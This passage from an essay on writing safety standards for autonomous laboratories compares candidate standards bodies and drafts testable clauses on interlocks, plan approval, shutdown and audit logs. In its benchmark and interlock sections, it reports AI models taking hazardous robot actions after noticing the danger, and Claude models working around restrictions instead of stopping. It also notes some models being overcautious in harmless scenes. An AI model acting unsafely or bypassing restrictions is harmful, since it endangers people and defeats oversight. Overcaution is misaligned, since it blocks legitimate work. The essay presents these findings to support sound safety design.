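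The Shanghai draft has some safety content. A user needs an assigned role, such as centrifuge operator, to run a machine, and the system is supposed to check environmental safety before and after an experiment. But its worked example, a distillation, shows that a safety standard would need much more. Several steps specify whether the program should stop or continue after an error, but the only command to turn off the heat comes near the end, after the main fraction has been collected. If the program stopped before that point, nothing in the example would turn off the heater. The example is only meant as an illustration, but programmers may copy it.

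Other Chinese documents are broader. EJCCCSE's *General technical requirements for intelligent and digital laboratories* (2025) is a consultation draft for companies that make fine chemicals. GDSX's *Scientific research laboratory* (2025), from an association of laboratory builders in Guangdong, is a published guide to facilities and safety management in research laboratories generally. Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First Autonomous Laboratory Alliance Launched in Beijing* (2026) describes an alliance that plans to announce its first group standards soon and has more than 100 prospective members, including equipment makers and certification bodies. If a Western society waits several years, its members' instruments may already follow Chinese documents.

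Apart from German involvement in ISO, European work is mainly about interoperability. Wolf, Wolton and colleagues, writing for the pharmaceutical engineering society ISPE, discuss the SiLA 2 and LADS standards. In the United States, the Society for Laboratory Automation and Screening (SLAS) held online sessions in August 2026 on a draft called Standards for Automated Science Education. Despite its name, the draft is meant as guidance for educators on the hardware, software and science students should know. It could usefully cover how to respond when a robot arm stops halfway into a fume hood.

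### The candidates compared

The table compares the organizations that could write the standard. "None known" means no known document or project specifically on the safety or operation of autonomous laboratories.

| Body | What it knows best | Standing | Closest work by December 2026 | Main drawback as sole author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Chemical Society | Chemical hazards, academic laboratories | Professional society that writes guidelines | None known; a revised general guide to hazard assessment is in production | Little robotics or control engineering |
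| Royal Society of Chemistry | Chemical hazards, British practice | Professional society | None known | The same gaps, with less reach in the US |
| IUPAC | Chemical terminology | International union of national chemistry bodies | None known | Far from the daily running of laboratories |
| American Physical Society | Physics research | Professional society | None known | Little chemistry or biology |
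| SLAS | Laboratory robots and their users | Professional society; publishes American standards for microplate dimensions | Draft education standards | Many members make or sell the equipment |
| ABSA International | Biosafety | Professional association | None known | Covers only biological work |
| American Society of Safety Professionals (ASSP) | Workplace safety, laboratory ventilation | Professional society and standards developer | A general risk management standard, Z310.1 | Few specialists in robots or AI |
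| IEEE | Robotics, control, software | Professional society and standards developer | P3466 and the 2026 projects | Little chemistry; companies have products at stake |
| ASTM International | Test methods, including for chemical hazards and robots | Standards developer | None known | No scientific field of its own to speak for |
| ISO and IEC | Equipment, robots, buildings | International standards developers | ISO 25753; IEC 61010-2-081 | The subject is split among committees |

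The American Chemical Society is the obvious choice for chemistry. *Chemical Safety Ecosystem of the American Chemical Society* (Mulcahy, Bocwinski and colleagues, 2026) describes a community of more than 230,000 people in 195 countries and regions. The society also influences teaching through its guidelines for bachelor's degree programs, which include a section on safety. It has written testable requirements before, such as the purity specifications from one of its committees that define "ACS grade" solvents.

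The American Chemical Society has less capacity for safety work than its membership suggests. According to Mulcahy and colleagues, the office that coordinates this work has two full-time staff, and the Division of Chemical Health and Safety has about 1,500 members. The division must follow set procedures to issue public statements for the society. The Committee on Chemical Safety is a better place to start because it reports to both the society's board and its council. Approval can still be slow. The committee proposed a policy statement on safety in 2019, and the society approved it in 2023.

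The society would also need to find industrial members for a balanced drafting committee. It has a subcommittee that brings companies and universities together on safety, but this group does not contribute to policy, regulation or standards.

Every candidate has interests that could affect the text. An equipment maker on an SLAS or IEEE committee would prefer requirements that its own machines already meet. P3466 belongs to the branch of IEEE where organizations, rather than individuals, take part and vote, so these interests are at least easy to see. University researchers may want fewer requirements because they would have to pay to meet them. The American Chemical Society's CAS division sells chemical databases, so it could benefit if the standard required laboratories to screen every plan against a database of hazardous reactions. CAS already offers an open Chemical Safety Library, which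 would be a good example to name in such a requirement.

ASTM deserves more attention than it gets in this debate. It already has specialists in chemical safety and automation, through its committees on the hazard potential of chemicals and on robotics and autonomous systems. It would still need a scientific society to bring in the people who run autonomous laboratories.

### The Texas Tech explosion and the hazard guide

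In 2010, an explosion at Texas Tech University injured a graduate student. The US Chemical Safety Board, an independent federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, found several safety lapses. It also found that the guidelines research institutions were using contained little guidance on potentially explosive materials, and that OSHA's guidelines did not specifically address this hazard.

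The board did not write the missing guidance itself. It asked the American Chemical Society for good practice guidance on how to assess and control hazards in research laboratories. The society formed a 12-member task force under Kimberly Jeskie, a hazard analysis specialist at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and published *Identifying and Evaluating Hazards in Research Laboratories* in September 2013. The society's announcement, *American Chemical Society issues guidelines for safer research laboratories* (2013), lists five methods from the guide:

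- chemical safety levels, which match precautions to the degree of hazard
- job hazard analysis, which goes through a task step by step
- what-if analysis, which asks what would happen if something failed
- checklists
- a structured way to write standard operating procedures

For each method, the guide discusses when to use it and where it falls short.

The clear request from a federal agency helped a great deal because the task force knew what the board wanted and why. The board's chair also spoke at the symposium that introduced the guide. The small group could concentrate on methods without having to get hundreds of laboratories to agree on a maximum quantity of each explosive compound.

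A guide to methods is hard to enforce because a laboratory can fill in a what-if table badly and still have followed the advice. It is also hard to keep up to date. Mulcahy and colleagues reported in January 2026 that a second edition was in production, more than 12 years after the first.

The guide's methods need some adaptation for autonomous laboratories. Researchers who follow the guide define the scope of the work and recognize the hazards in every step of an experiment. In the imagined laboratory, a hazard analysis would have to cover every step that the planner is allowed to choose overnight. The second edition could include a chapter on this, which may be the quickest way for the society to publish anything on autonomous laboratories.

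### Lasers in research

The Laser Institute of America, a professional society, is responsible for the Z136 series of American consensus standards on laser safety. Z136.1 is the parent document. Other parts adapt it to particular settings, such as hospitals and schools, and Z136.8 covers lasers in research, development and testing.

Research needed its own part because scientists use lasers differently from ordinary customers. A laser cutter comes from the factory with an enclosure and an interlock that turns off the beam when someone opens the door. In a physics laboratory, a student may build the laser, run the beam across an open table, and bypass an interlock to align the mirrors. A rule that simply required the enclosure to stay closed would prevent much of this work.

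The laser standards deal with this by giving authority to a named person, the laser safety officer, who evaluates the hazards, can approve substitute controls when the usual ones are impractical, and can stop unsafe work. The text therefore does not have to anticipate every arrangement of mirrors. Hazard classes also help. They are based on measurable properties of the beam, so two competent people should usually put the same laser in the same class.

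An autonomous laboratory could have a similar officer, who would decide how much freedom the planner gets and which changes need a new review. This would suit laboratories whose equipment changes every week. It would work less well overnight, when the planner might propose a different solvent while the officer is asleep, so the officer's decisions would have to take the form of limits that equipment can enforce. Planners also have no equivalent of the laser classes, since the autonomy levels do not measure danger.

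Under the laser model, the Laser Institute of America has a conflict of interest. It also sells training for laser safety officers, so stricter training requirements could increase its income. This does not make the requirements wrong, but a society in the same position should allow other organizations to offer the training.

### The boiler code

Steam boilers exploded often in the United States in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Massachusetts wrote boiler rules after a deadly explosion at a shoe factory. Other states and cities began to write different ones, so a boiler that was legal in one state might be illegal in the next. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) appointed a committee to write a single code that any state could adopt.

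The engineering society's boiler code sets requirements for materials, design, construction and testing. States and cities adopted it into law one by one, which made compliance a legal duty. Manufacturers that show they can meet the code may put a certification mark on their boilers, and authorized inspectors, many of whom work for insurers, check the work. A buyer or state official can look for the mark instead of redoing the calculations.

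Manufacturers had a strong reason to support the code because one set of rules was cheaper to follow than many. Owners and insurers wanted fewer explosions, and states wanted rules without having to write them. The physics also helped, because an inspector can measure the thickness of a steel plate and test a vessel under pressure, and the plate changes little from one month to the next.

Autonomous laboratories have few of these advantages so far. States are not writing conflicting rules that would give equipment makers a reason to want a single standard, and few accidents have been recorded. The boiler code is a good model for interlocks, since a mark on the reactor could certify its pressure relief and temperature cutoff. But the mark would give an inspector little information about a planner that the laboratory replaced last week, so the code is a poor model for planners.

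ASME's example also shows how much work follows publication. A code with legal force needs a permanent committee to answer questions about what its clauses mean, and staff to run certification. A chemistry society with two safety staff should not promise this work in a first edition.

### Guideline, report, standard or amendment

A society can choose among several forms, starting with one and moving to another later if needed. A technical report collects information and sets no requirements. A technical specification, as ISO uses the term, can set requirements while a subject is still developing, and its approval process is lighter than that for a full standard. The times in the table are rough estimates based partly on the cases in this section.

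| Form | Cost to the society | Speed | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline | Low: a small expert group and an editor | One to three years | None, unless an employer or funder requires it |
| Technical report | Low to moderate | One to three years | None; it informs later work |
| Technical specification | Moderate: a committee and a lighter approval process | Two to three years | Voluntary requirements that a laboratory can test |
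| Consensus standard | High: a balanced committee, ballots, appeals and upkeep | Two years with a good text to start from, often four or more without | Voluntary, but contracts, insurers and regulators can require it |
| Amendment to an existing code or standard | Low: a few experts and a written proposal | Depends on the other body's revision cycle | The same as the document it amends, which may be law |

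Budgets are hard to find. Quantum Zeitgeist's *SLAS to Develop 2026 Lab Automation Guidelines* reports that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation gave SLAS $199,884 for the multi-year education project. That is a reasonable order-of-magnitude estimate of the budget for an openly available guideline. The main resource a consensus standard needs is usually people's time. If 20 committee members each spend 10 days a year on it for three years, they use 600 working days. The society also has to pay for staff, legal advice and meetings.

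Many standards developers recover some of their costs by selling the text, which means fewer people read it. IEC charges 68 Swiss francs for the 33 pages of IEC 61010-2-081. A university can afford that, but a graduate student who wants to check one clause will probably not buy it. The American Chemical Society's hazard guide is free. A society writing a safety standard that students need to read should try to raise the money in advance and give the text away.

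Committees can produce a consensus standard reasonably quickly when a good text already exists. ASSP based Z310.1 on ISO 31000, an international guideline on risk management. Gaulin's *ASSP Publishes First US-Based Standard for Risk Assessment and Management* reports that American experts decided in 2024 that users needed something simpler and more practical, and that a committee with 28 member organizations published the standard in 2026. By contrast, the IEEE project on high-throughput laboratories has been open since March 2024 and has not published a standard, and ISO's laboratory design committee has published one standard since 2021.

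Guidance on applying a standard can also appear years after the standard itself. ISO 35001, on managing biological risk, was published in 2019, but ISO's *Implementation guidance for biorisk management for laboratories and other related organizations* (2026), a technical specification that explains how to apply it, did not come out until January 2026. In the meantime, laboratories had to work out much of the practical detail themselves. A standard for autonomous laboratories should come with at least one worked example from the start.

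When a gap clearly belongs in another body's standard, the simplest way to address it is to propose an amendment. For example, the fire-alarm link belongs in NFPA 45, and electrical requirements for automated equipment belong in IEC 61010-2-081. Hospital laboratories have their own safety standard, ISO 15190, and ISO has begun a third edition of it. A society can send proposals for all three without setting up its own standards program, but the committee responsible for each standard controls the schedule and may reject them.

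A guideline is the best form for the American Chemical Society's first publication because it could be ready soonest and would let laboratories try out the requirements before anyone votes on them. The drafters should word the main points so that an inspector could check them. For example, "The laboratory shall keep a written description of the safe state for each machine and test it every six months" would be more useful to a later standards committee than "Consider how the system will shut down." The committee could put the first wording almost directly into a standard, although trials may show that six months is the wrong interval.

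The guideline may never become a standard. The 2013 hazard guide is valuable, but it is still a guide. Before starting, the society should agree with a standards developer on a date for submitting the tested text, and publish that date.

### Whether scientific societies are the right authors

*Safe-SDL* argues for scientific societies on the grounds that their members have the technical knowledge, and this holds for the chemistry. A chemist who has worked with nitrations knows that a ten-degree change may matter, while a committee of robot specialists might not think to ask about it.

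If the imagined laboratory's reactor starts to overheat at night, a safe response depends on several kinds of expertise. A chemist can choose the temperature at which heating must stop. A control engineer knows that the cutoff should not depend on the same sensor and computer that caused the problem. A robotics specialist knows whether the arm can let go of a vial safely when it loses power. A security specialist will ask who else can log in and raise the limit. A chemistry society acting alone would probably write the temperature requirement well and leave out parts of the others.

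*Safe-SDL* supports the same point, since its affiliations include AI institutes, a technology company and a school of integrated circuits. Much of the relevant engineering knowledge is in IEEE. One IEEE project, the *Guide for Verification of Autonomous Systems*, covers how to check that an autonomous system does what it should, how to manage faults, and how to supply evidence for certification. Once the guide is finished, drafters of a laboratory standard could refer to it instead of inventing their own method.

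Engineers also have gaps in their knowledge. An industrial robot standard can specify how fast an arm may move near a person, but the right speed is different if the arm is carrying an open flask of acid. The relevant knowledge is in both fields, and neither group will notice everything the other leaves out. Scientific societies should write the chemical, biological and physical requirements, and they are best placed to persuade their own members to follow the standard, but they should not write all of it alone.

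One solution is a joint committee, in which two or more bodies appoint members and approve the same text. It brings the specialists together, but it can be slow because each body has its own approval process and may want to publish and sell the result. Before drafting, the partners should agree in writing on who owns the text, who answers questions about it, and whose procedures apply. The simplest arrangement is for one body to run the formal process and the others to nominate members.

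The standard should have a shared core and a separate part for each field, as IEC 61010 and the laser standards do. The core would contain the requirements already suggested for the first edition, which apply to every autonomous laboratory. A chemistry part would cover runaway reactions and unknown products, and a biology part would cover containment. A physics part might be very short, since it could refer to Z136.8 for lasers.

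This structure also takes work to maintain. IEC lists two main changes in the 2019 edition of Part 2-081, one of which adapts it to an amendment of the core standard. Whenever the core changes, each part may need a new edition, so a laboratory that does both chemistry and biology could have to follow three documents, the core and two parts, revised on different schedules. Two parts are manageable at first. A society should add a third only when laboratories in that field ask for it and enough people volunteer to maintain it.

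ASSP would be a good body to run the formal process in the United States. It already publishes the laboratory ventilation standard, its members include the safety staff who would use the new document, and Z310.1 shows that it can finish a standard in about two years under favorable conditions. The American Chemical Society and ABSA could write the parts for their fields, and IEEE's robotics society and SLAS could nominate specialists for the core.

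IEEE would be a reasonable choice instead of ASSP because the core is largely about control and software. It would be the better choice if most of the requirements turned out to be for equipment makers. But the requirements in the narrow first edition are mostly for laboratories, and university safety offices are more likely to notice a document from ASSP. If ASSP declined, ASTM would be a good alternative.

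The Royal Society of Chemistry and IUPAC could review the text from the beginning, which would help remove American assumptions. The drafters should define terms such as "planner" and "safe state" without referring to OSHA or NFPA, and put the American references in an annex. Another country could then replace the annex and keep the rest. If the standard works in several countries, its sponsors could propose it to ISO, whose laboratory design and robotics committees would both need to be involved.

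## Writing the technical safety requirements

Two inspectors who visit the same laboratory should reach the same verdict on every clause of a safety standard. A clause such as "Laboratories should take care that reactors do not overheat" makes this impossible, because one inspector might accept supervision by a careful student and the other might want a second thermometer. A laboratory could also ignore this clause and still comply, because standards use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

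To write a better clause, the drafters take one hazard and work out what could cause it, what measurement would give warning, what limit applies, what acts at that limit, and how an inspector could make it act. In the imagined university laboratory, the sensor in the overnight reactor may slip out of the liquid, so the protection needs a sensor of its own. The clause might read:

> A device that shares no sensor or software with the reactor's controller shall turn off the heater before the contents reach the vessel's maximum temperature.

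An inspector can test this by filling the vessel with water, setting a low maximum, and lifting the controller's sensor out.

### Prescriptive clauses, performance clauses and safety cases

A prescriptive clause names the equipment or method a laboratory must use, while a performance clause states the required result and lets the laboratory choose the method. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a whole system is safe enough for a stated use. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, is built around the safety case.

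| Approach | Example for a reactor | What the inspector does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive clause | Add the reagent over at least 30 minutes | Reads the pump's log | Wrong for some reactions |
| Performance clause | Keep the heat release below a set share of the cooling capacity | Checks the calculation and tests the cooling | Someone in the laboratory must be able to do the calculation |
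| Safety case | Argue that no plan can cause a runaway reaction, with evidence for each step | Looks for missing hazards and weak evidence | Needs an expert reviewer, and good writing can hide a gap |

Performance clauses suit most of a first edition because laboratories use very different equipment and change it often. Prescriptive clauses are better where letting laboratories choose has no benefit, such as the position of an emergency stop button. A small university group would struggle to write a full safety case, and few safety officers could review one. The standard could reserve safety cases for laboratories that want to go beyond its ordinary limits, for example by letting a planner work with explosives.

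### A worked example

Suppose the planner proposes adding 2 mol of a reagent to a flask at 25 °C. The reaction releases 100 kJ per mole. The mixture weighs 1 kg and has a heat capacity of 2 kJ/(kg K), so 2 kJ warms it by one degree. The cooling system removes 100 W, and the mixture boils at 66 °C.

If the pump adds everything at once, the reaction releases 200 kJ before the cooling can do much:

temperature rise = (2 mol × 100 kJ/mol) ÷ (1 kg × 2 kJ/(kg K)) = 100 K

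The mixture would boil long before it reached 125 °C. Over 30 minutes, the same 200 kJ comes out at an average of 111 W, 11 W more than the cooling can remove, so the mixture would be about 10 degrees warmer by the end. Over 60 minutes, the average is 56 W, which the cooling can handle. Thirty minutes was slow enough in the case that *Safe-SDL* describes but would be too fast here, which is why the prescriptive clause in the table is a poor one.

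The laboratory also has to plan for the cooling to fail. If the pump stops, the reagent already in the flask will keep reacting. Warming the mixture by 41 degrees to its boiling point takes 82 kJ, so at most 0.82 mol of reagent may be unreacted at any time.

Slow addition does not guarantee this, because if the reaction is slow, reagent builds up while the thermometer stays at 25 °C. If the reagent reacts at a rate proportional to the amount present and its half-life is longer than about 19 minutes, more than 0.82 mol remains in the flask at the end of a one-hour addition.

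The temperature at which the interlock acts also matters. If it acts at 35 °C, only 31 degrees remain before boiling, and the permitted amount falls to 0.62 mol. A clause that covers all this could read:

> Before an automated addition to a reaction that gives off heat, the laboratory shall show that (a) the heat release will not exceed 60 percent of the measured cooling capacity, and (b) if cooling fails when the mixture is at the interlock's trip temperature, the unreacted reagent cannot heat it to boiling or decomposition.

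The 60 percent figure is a judgment that a committee would have to debate. With it, the 60-minute addition passes part (a) and the 30-minute addition fails.

The interlock is a second temperature sensor and a relay that cuts power to the dosing pump and heater at 35 °C but leaves the stirrer and cooling on. A coolant flow switch and a stirring sensor should trip the same relay, because reagent that collects in an unstirred layer may react all at once when stirring resumes. A small dosing syringe adds inexpensive protection. If it holds only 0.5 mol and a fault empties it at once, the mixture warms by 25 degrees to 50 °C. The planner then needs four fills, with a check before each that the previous one has reacted.

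A technician can run the test without the reagent. The technician puts 1 kg of solvent in the flask, heats it with a 100 W electric heater for an hour, and checks that the cooling holds the temperature at 25 °C. The technician then pumps in more solvent and shuts off the coolant. The pump must stop within five seconds and stay off when the planner orders another addition. The technician also warms the second sensor to 35 °C and then unplugs it. The relay must trip both times, because it has to respond to a broken sensor as well as a high temperature.

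The calculation assumes perfect stirring, a steady addition, a constant heat capacity and no side reactions. It includes the reagent's mass in the 1 kg and ignores heat lost through the glass. It also treats the cooling as a constant 100 W, although real cooling varies with the coolant temperature, the liquid level and the thickness of the mixture. The least certain number for a new reaction is the heat it releases. If the true figure were 200 kJ/mol, the limit would fall from 0.82 mol to 0.41 mol. A laboratory that does not know the figure should measure it in a calorimeter or start with amounts so small that a large error would not matter.

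### How well AI models recognize laboratory hazards

The planner could make these checks itself if AI models were reliable enough. Researchers have built several benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, to find out whether the models are.

*LabSafety Bench* (2024) has 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 written scenarios. In one scenario, a technician mixes chemicals that release toxic gas near cardboard boxes. One model's answer included a spill and the blocked escape route but not the gas. None of the 19 models tested, all now old, scored above 70 percent on identifying hazards.

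*LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested models with pictures instead of written descriptions. A robot with cameras on its head, torso and wrists photographed a workbench, a fume hood and a sink, and the researchers built 164 tasks around the images. The models answered multiple-choice questions, and also listed the hazards and planned the work in their own words. Their scores were about 32 points lower on average on the open answers than on the multiple-choice questions. On the open answers, people with relevant training scored 87.3 out of 100 and the best model, GPT-5.2, scored 53.7. GPT-5.2 also underestimated the danger in about a third of the high-risk tasks, compared with 5.5 percent for people. The models often overlooked transparent glassware.

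Sun and colleagues also found a problem with using one AI model to check another. An AI judge gave GPT-4o's plans an average score of 78 out of 100, but only 33 percent of the plans matched what experts would do. A standard should not allow a second model's approval to be the only check on a dangerous plan.

The best evidence on current models comes from *SayDo* (Alt, 2026), which gave six models innocent instructions in scenes that contained a hazard. One instruction was to put anything that needed to stay cold in the fridge, but one item was a *Salmonella* culture and the fridge was for reagents. Six of the 11 tasks were set in a laboratory and five in a kitchen. Four of the laboratory tasks were adapted from *LabSafety Bench*. If a model refused, a scripted operator pressed it up to three times. Overall, models chose the hazardous action in 14 percent of trials when they answered in a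 chat and in 47 percent when they controlled a simulated robot arm.

Models varied widely around the average. The rate for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rose from 2 percent in chat to 80 percent on the robot arm, and the other two open-weight models, whose developers publish them for anyone to run, also became much less safe. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol stayed at or below 10 percent in every setting, and Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11 and 31 percent. In 73 percent of the unsafe trials, the model had pointed out the hazard before going ahead, so better knowledge of chemistry would not have prevented those failures.

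These rates do not predict accidents in a real laboratory, because Alt designed the scenes to be hazardous, ran the models at a low reasoning setting and used a simulator. The safest models were also sometimes too cautious in harmless scenes, which would be a daily nuisance. Still, even a rate of a few percent is far too high for the only protection on a reactor.

### The operational design domain and approval of plans

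For the imagined laboratory, the operational design domain could be a two-page list of permitted materials, maximum quantities, temperatures and operations, with separate limits for day and night. It must also cover combinations, since bleach and hydrochloric acid may both be on the list but release chlorine gas when mixed. Nobody can list every dangerous mixture, so the safest rule is that anything not on the list, including combinations, is outside the domain.

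> The laboratory shall keep a written operational design domain. Software that the planner cannot change shall reject every plan outside that domain unless a named person has approved the plan.

An inspector can submit a plan that exceeds a mass limit by one gram and see whether the system rejects it. The inspector should also submit a plan with the right number in the wrong unit, and one that combines two permitted materials in a forbidden way.

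A person can approve each plan individually when the laboratory runs a few experiments a day. With hundreds, the approver soon clicks "yes" without reading, a danger that *Safe-SDL* also recognizes. It is better to approve a range in the afternoon, such as six solvents and temperatures up to 60 °C, and let the planner choose experiments within it overnight. Plans outside the range wait until morning for a person to approve them.

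The command sent to a device must be identical to the one that passed the safety checks, as *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes. The test is to change one quantity after approval and confirm that the plan no longer runs.

### The Safe-SDL design step by step

*Safe-SDL* expresses the operational design domain as mathematical constraints that a computer can enforce during an experiment, as the flask in the worked example illustrates.

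The first step is to describe the laboratory as a state, *x*, which is a list of numbers such as temperatures, pressures, positions and amounts of material. Each rule becomes a function that must not exceed zero. The constraint set contains all the states that obey every rule:

C = {x : cᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for every rule i}

A limit of 35 °C becomes c(x) = T − 35, where T is the temperature.

The second step is to define the safe set, which contains the states where a function h(x) is zero or more. For the temperature limit, h(x) = 35 − T, so h is the number of degrees left before the limit. The safe set has to be smaller than the constraint set because some states obey all the rules now but will inevitably break them later, such as a flask at 25 °C with 2 mol of unreacted reagent. A second function, h₂(x) = 66 − T − 50n, excludes such states, where n is the number of moles unreacted and each mole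 can heat the mixture by 50 degrees. A state is safe only if both functions are at least zero.

The third step limits how fast the system may approach the edge of the safe set. This is the control barrier condition. If the state changes according to dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the command, then the command must satisfy:

∇h(x) · [f(x) + g(x)u] ≥ −α(h(x))

The left side is the rate at which h changes. The function α is zero at the edge and grows with distance from it. A common choice is α(h) = γh, where γ is a positive constant. If γ is 0.001 per second, the flask may warm by up to 0.01 °C per second at 25 °C. The reaction may then release up to 120 W of heat, 20 W more than the cooling removes. This limit falls to 104 W at 33 °C and to 100 W at 35 °C, where the flask may warm no further.

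The fourth step corrects the planner's command as little as possible. The software finds the permitted command u* closest to the planner's command u_AI:

u* = the u that minimizes ‖u − u_AI‖², subject to the barrier condition for every h

If the planner specifies an addition rate that would produce 200 W at 25 °C, the software slows the pump to the 120 W rate. It leaves a 56 W rate unchanged. Slower addition may give a different product, which could spoil the experiment, so the system has to record the correction. The 60 W limit in the draft clause is stricter because it applies to the plan, whereas this correction acts once the experiment is running.

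The last part of the design is a sequence of checks around each operation. When the planner creates a request, the system locks the equipment involved, so that no other program can use it, and reads the sensors. It then simulates the whole operation, including temperatures along the way, and tests the result against the constraint set and the safe set. The machines execute the command only after these checks pass. Afterward, the system checks that the real state matches the intended one. If any step fails, the system stops the operation and records the failure in a signed log.

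All this depends on an accurate model and working sensors. If the temperature sensor has slipped out of the liquid, the software will receive a reading of 25 °C and permit the full rate. If the reagent reacts more slowly than the model predicts, n will be wrong, and few laboratories can measure n directly. The software also needs a command that can correct the problem, and it has none when the pump is off, the cooling is at its maximum and the temperature is still rising.

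Version 1.0 of *Safe-SDL* leaves empirical deployment results to later versions. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues, a partly overlapping team, used the name Safe-SDL for a related safety check in a larger system. Its safety had not yet been systematically tested on real hardware. A standard could accept control barrier functions as one way to meet a performance clause, but it should not require them yet.

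### Interlocks and safe shutdown

An interlock protects against a bad plan only if the planner cannot override it, so a temperature limit in a settings file that the planner can edit is not an interlock. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

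> The planner shall have no command, password or network connection that can disable, reset or change an interlock. A bypass shall require a physical key and shall end automatically after a stated time.

As with lasers, researchers sometimes have a good reason to bypass an interlock, and a total ban will encourage them to wire around it secretly. Controlling the bypass with a key and a timer keeps it visible and brief.

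A laboratory needs more than an emergency stop button to shut down safely. It should decide what each machine does when it loses power, the network or a sensor, and whether those responses are safe together.

| Loss | Reactor | Robot arm | Mobile robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Heater and pump stop; a battery runs the stirrer and cooling | Brakes lock and the gripper stays closed | Stops, on its own battery, away from the exit |
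| Network | Local controller stops the addition and heating; stirring and cooling continue | Puts down any vial and parks | Goes to its parking place |
| Sensor | Heater and pump stop if the faulty sensor protects the reactor | Stops if it no longer knows its position | Stops if it can no longer see obstacles |

The battery has to last as long as the reaction can produce heat. The laboratory can estimate this time from the same figures as in the worked example. The on-call instructions should also cover a robot arm that has stopped while holding a flask of acid.

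A lost sensor is harder to notice than a power cut because software may keep using the last reading. Zhang and colleagues propose marking every missing or outdated reading as such, even when the software has filled the gap with an estimate. If a safety reading is invalid, or a device stops sending its regular "heartbeat" signal, their design blocks new commands and begins a preset safe response. The checks continue while the laboratory waits for something to react or cool, when a person would probably have stepped away.

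An inspector should ask the laboratory to demonstrate each row of the table with harmless materials. Staff switch off the power, unplug the network cable and disconnect a sensor while the machines are working. No machine should restart by itself when the power returns, because the contents of a flask may have changed during the outage.

### Unattended work and operator competence

A standard that limits unattended operation has to define "unattended." It could reasonably call a laboratory unattended when no competent person could reach it within ten minutes. The laboratory would then set lower limits for unattended hours. In the worked example, it could allow up to 0.62 mol of unreacted reagent while someone is present, but only one 0.5 mol syringe at a time overnight.

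> During unattended work, an on-call person shall acknowledge each safety alarm within 15 minutes. If nobody does, the laboratory shall go to its safe state.

The on-call student also needs to know whether it is safe to go in. A display outside the door could show the hood's airflow, the gas readings, the contents of each vessel and the state of every interlock. If the display is blank or its data are old, the student stays out and calls for help.

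Cameras can help, within limits. Chemist Eye scored 88 percent for spotting hazards and 95 percent for decisions. Munguia-Galeano and colleagues obtained these scores by replaying recordings from the Liverpool laboratory in a simulation, because setting a real fire near the robots would have been too dangerous. The 95 percent came from trials in which software removed the dangerous positions from the list before the AI model chose one. In the fire trials where the models chose from the full list, they succeeded only one to four times out of ten.

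False alarms were also common. In images with several people, the more accurate of the two AI models that ran locally wrongly reported about one in six upright people as possibly hurt. It took 12 seconds to check an image. The researchers note that a solvent fire can spread within seconds, probably before the robots could get clear. In the 2025 preprint, Munguia-Galeano and colleagues wrote that such models were promising for alerting people but could not yet be trusted to make safety decisions autonomously. The team used small models that are now old, and no one has published Chemist Eye results for the current leading models.

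Camera systems perform better when given the written protocol. In *A Multimodal Framework Integrating Procedural Texts and Visual Perception*, Xu and Zhao (2026) did this with videos of molecular biology work and cut what they call the missing rate from 65 percent to about 34 percent. Despite this large improvement, the system is still too unreliable to replace a gas detector. Standards writers should therefore give no credit for cameras when deciding which interlocks a laboratory needs.

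Operators need different skills from ordinary laboratory staff. Munguia-Galeano and colleagues point out that autonomous laboratories employ engineers and computer scientists who may have little training in chemical safety. Chemists may not know how to free a vial from a stopped robot arm. A drill is a better requirement than 20 hours of training, which would be easy to check but would not show that anyone had learned anything. The inspector picks someone from the on-call list, starts a simulated alarm, and watches whether that person can stop the machines, find out what is in the flask, and decide correctly whether to enter. Anyone who approves plans should also be able to explain the heat calculation for one of them.

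### Re-approval after a model or software update

A new planner may be better at chemistry but worse at following limits. The same model can also behave differently in a new role, as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did when Alt moved it from chat to a robot arm. A laboratory that has used a model to suggest experiments therefore needs a new approval before the model controls equipment.

The standard should base the amount of retesting on the type of change. If the laboratory replaces only the planner, and the interlocks do not depend on it, staff can run a fixed set of test plans. The set should include both dangerous and ordinary plans, because a system that blocks everything would pass a test made up only of dangerous ones. If the laboratory changes an interlock or the software that checks plans, it should repeat the full tests with harmless materials. Updates will then take much less work in laboratories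 that keep the planner separate from the checking software and interlocks.

> The laboratory shall record the version of every program that can affect a safety decision. It shall not use a changed version until that version has passed the required tests.

Many laboratories will rent a planner over the internet, and the provider may update it without telling them. The contract should guarantee a fixed version or advance notice of updates. If it does not, the laboratory can run a short set of test plans every morning, which will catch large changes but may miss small ones.

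*Safe-SDL* suggests that a system should complete a number of operations, typically hundreds, without incident before it gets more autonomy. But after 300 runs without incident, the true incident rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100, at the 95 percent confidence level. That rate may be acceptable for mixing salt solutions, but it is too high for nitrations.

### Records that show what happened

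If the reactor overheats overnight, investigators need to know whether the planner specified the wrong temperature, the safety check passed a bad plan, or the heater failed to follow a correct command. An ordinary equipment log may show only that the heater was on.

Zhang and colleagues propose a minimum record for each event:

- an identifier that links the event to the experiment and to whatever caused it
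- the sensor readings, with units, times, calibration and any fault
- the exact command
- the device's reply and whether it finished the job
- the safety decision, the reason for it, and any human override
- the versions and settings of the software

The design uses separate replies for "accepted" and "completed" because a pump may accept a command, queue it and never carry it out. The record also includes differences between the devices' clocks, because messages may not arrive in the order the events happened.

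They would also stop the laboratory from sending new commands when it cannot save the record. This rule is sensible for starting an experiment, but the standard should exempt protective actions such as cooling, which must continue even when the disk is full. The planner should be able to add to the record but not edit or delete it.

The inspector tests the record by choosing a run from last month and asking staff to explain, from the record alone, why the planner chose one particular step and what the machines then did. As of October 2026, Zhang and colleagues had working software that stored commands, device events and raw messages, but had only proposed the links between causes and effects. A first edition could require the listed information in any format and leave a common format for later.

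### If planners became very reliable

Some of these clauses exist because today's planners make mistakes. If planners stopped making those mistakes, the case for human approval of plans would weaken. A tired student might then approve more bad plans, and reject more good ones, than the planner would alone. The committee could put the approval rules in an annex with a review date, so that it can relax them without reopening the whole standard.

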